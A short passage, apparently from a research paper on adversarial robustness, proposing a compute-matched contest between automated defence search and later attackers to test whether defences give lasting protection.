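A contest could settle much of the dispute over threats that certificates don't cover. Suppose each side gets 100 GPU-hours. The defender uses them for the search, including failed candidates and final training, then freezes the defence and publishes its code and weights. The attackers start only after that and can use any method, including A3, attacks that use only outputs, language-model agents and human experts. For comparison, the attackers run a new search of the same size against a plain adversarially trained network, also built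 with 100 GPU-hours.

The attackers should report accuracy throughout their attack and continue past 100 hours, because real attackers may have more computing time. If the accuracy of the defence found by automated search levels off well above the plain network's, the search has produced lasting protection. If it keeps falling towards the plain network's, the early lead came from being harder to attack, which might still deter an attacker with little computing time. The fall in the k-winners-take-all network's accuracy from 63.56% to 17.70% shows why a short contest isn't enough.

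The defender could then revise the defence and start another round, as long as the attackers also start again. Rerunning the first round's attacks would only show that the defender had fixed the weaknesses those attacks exploited.
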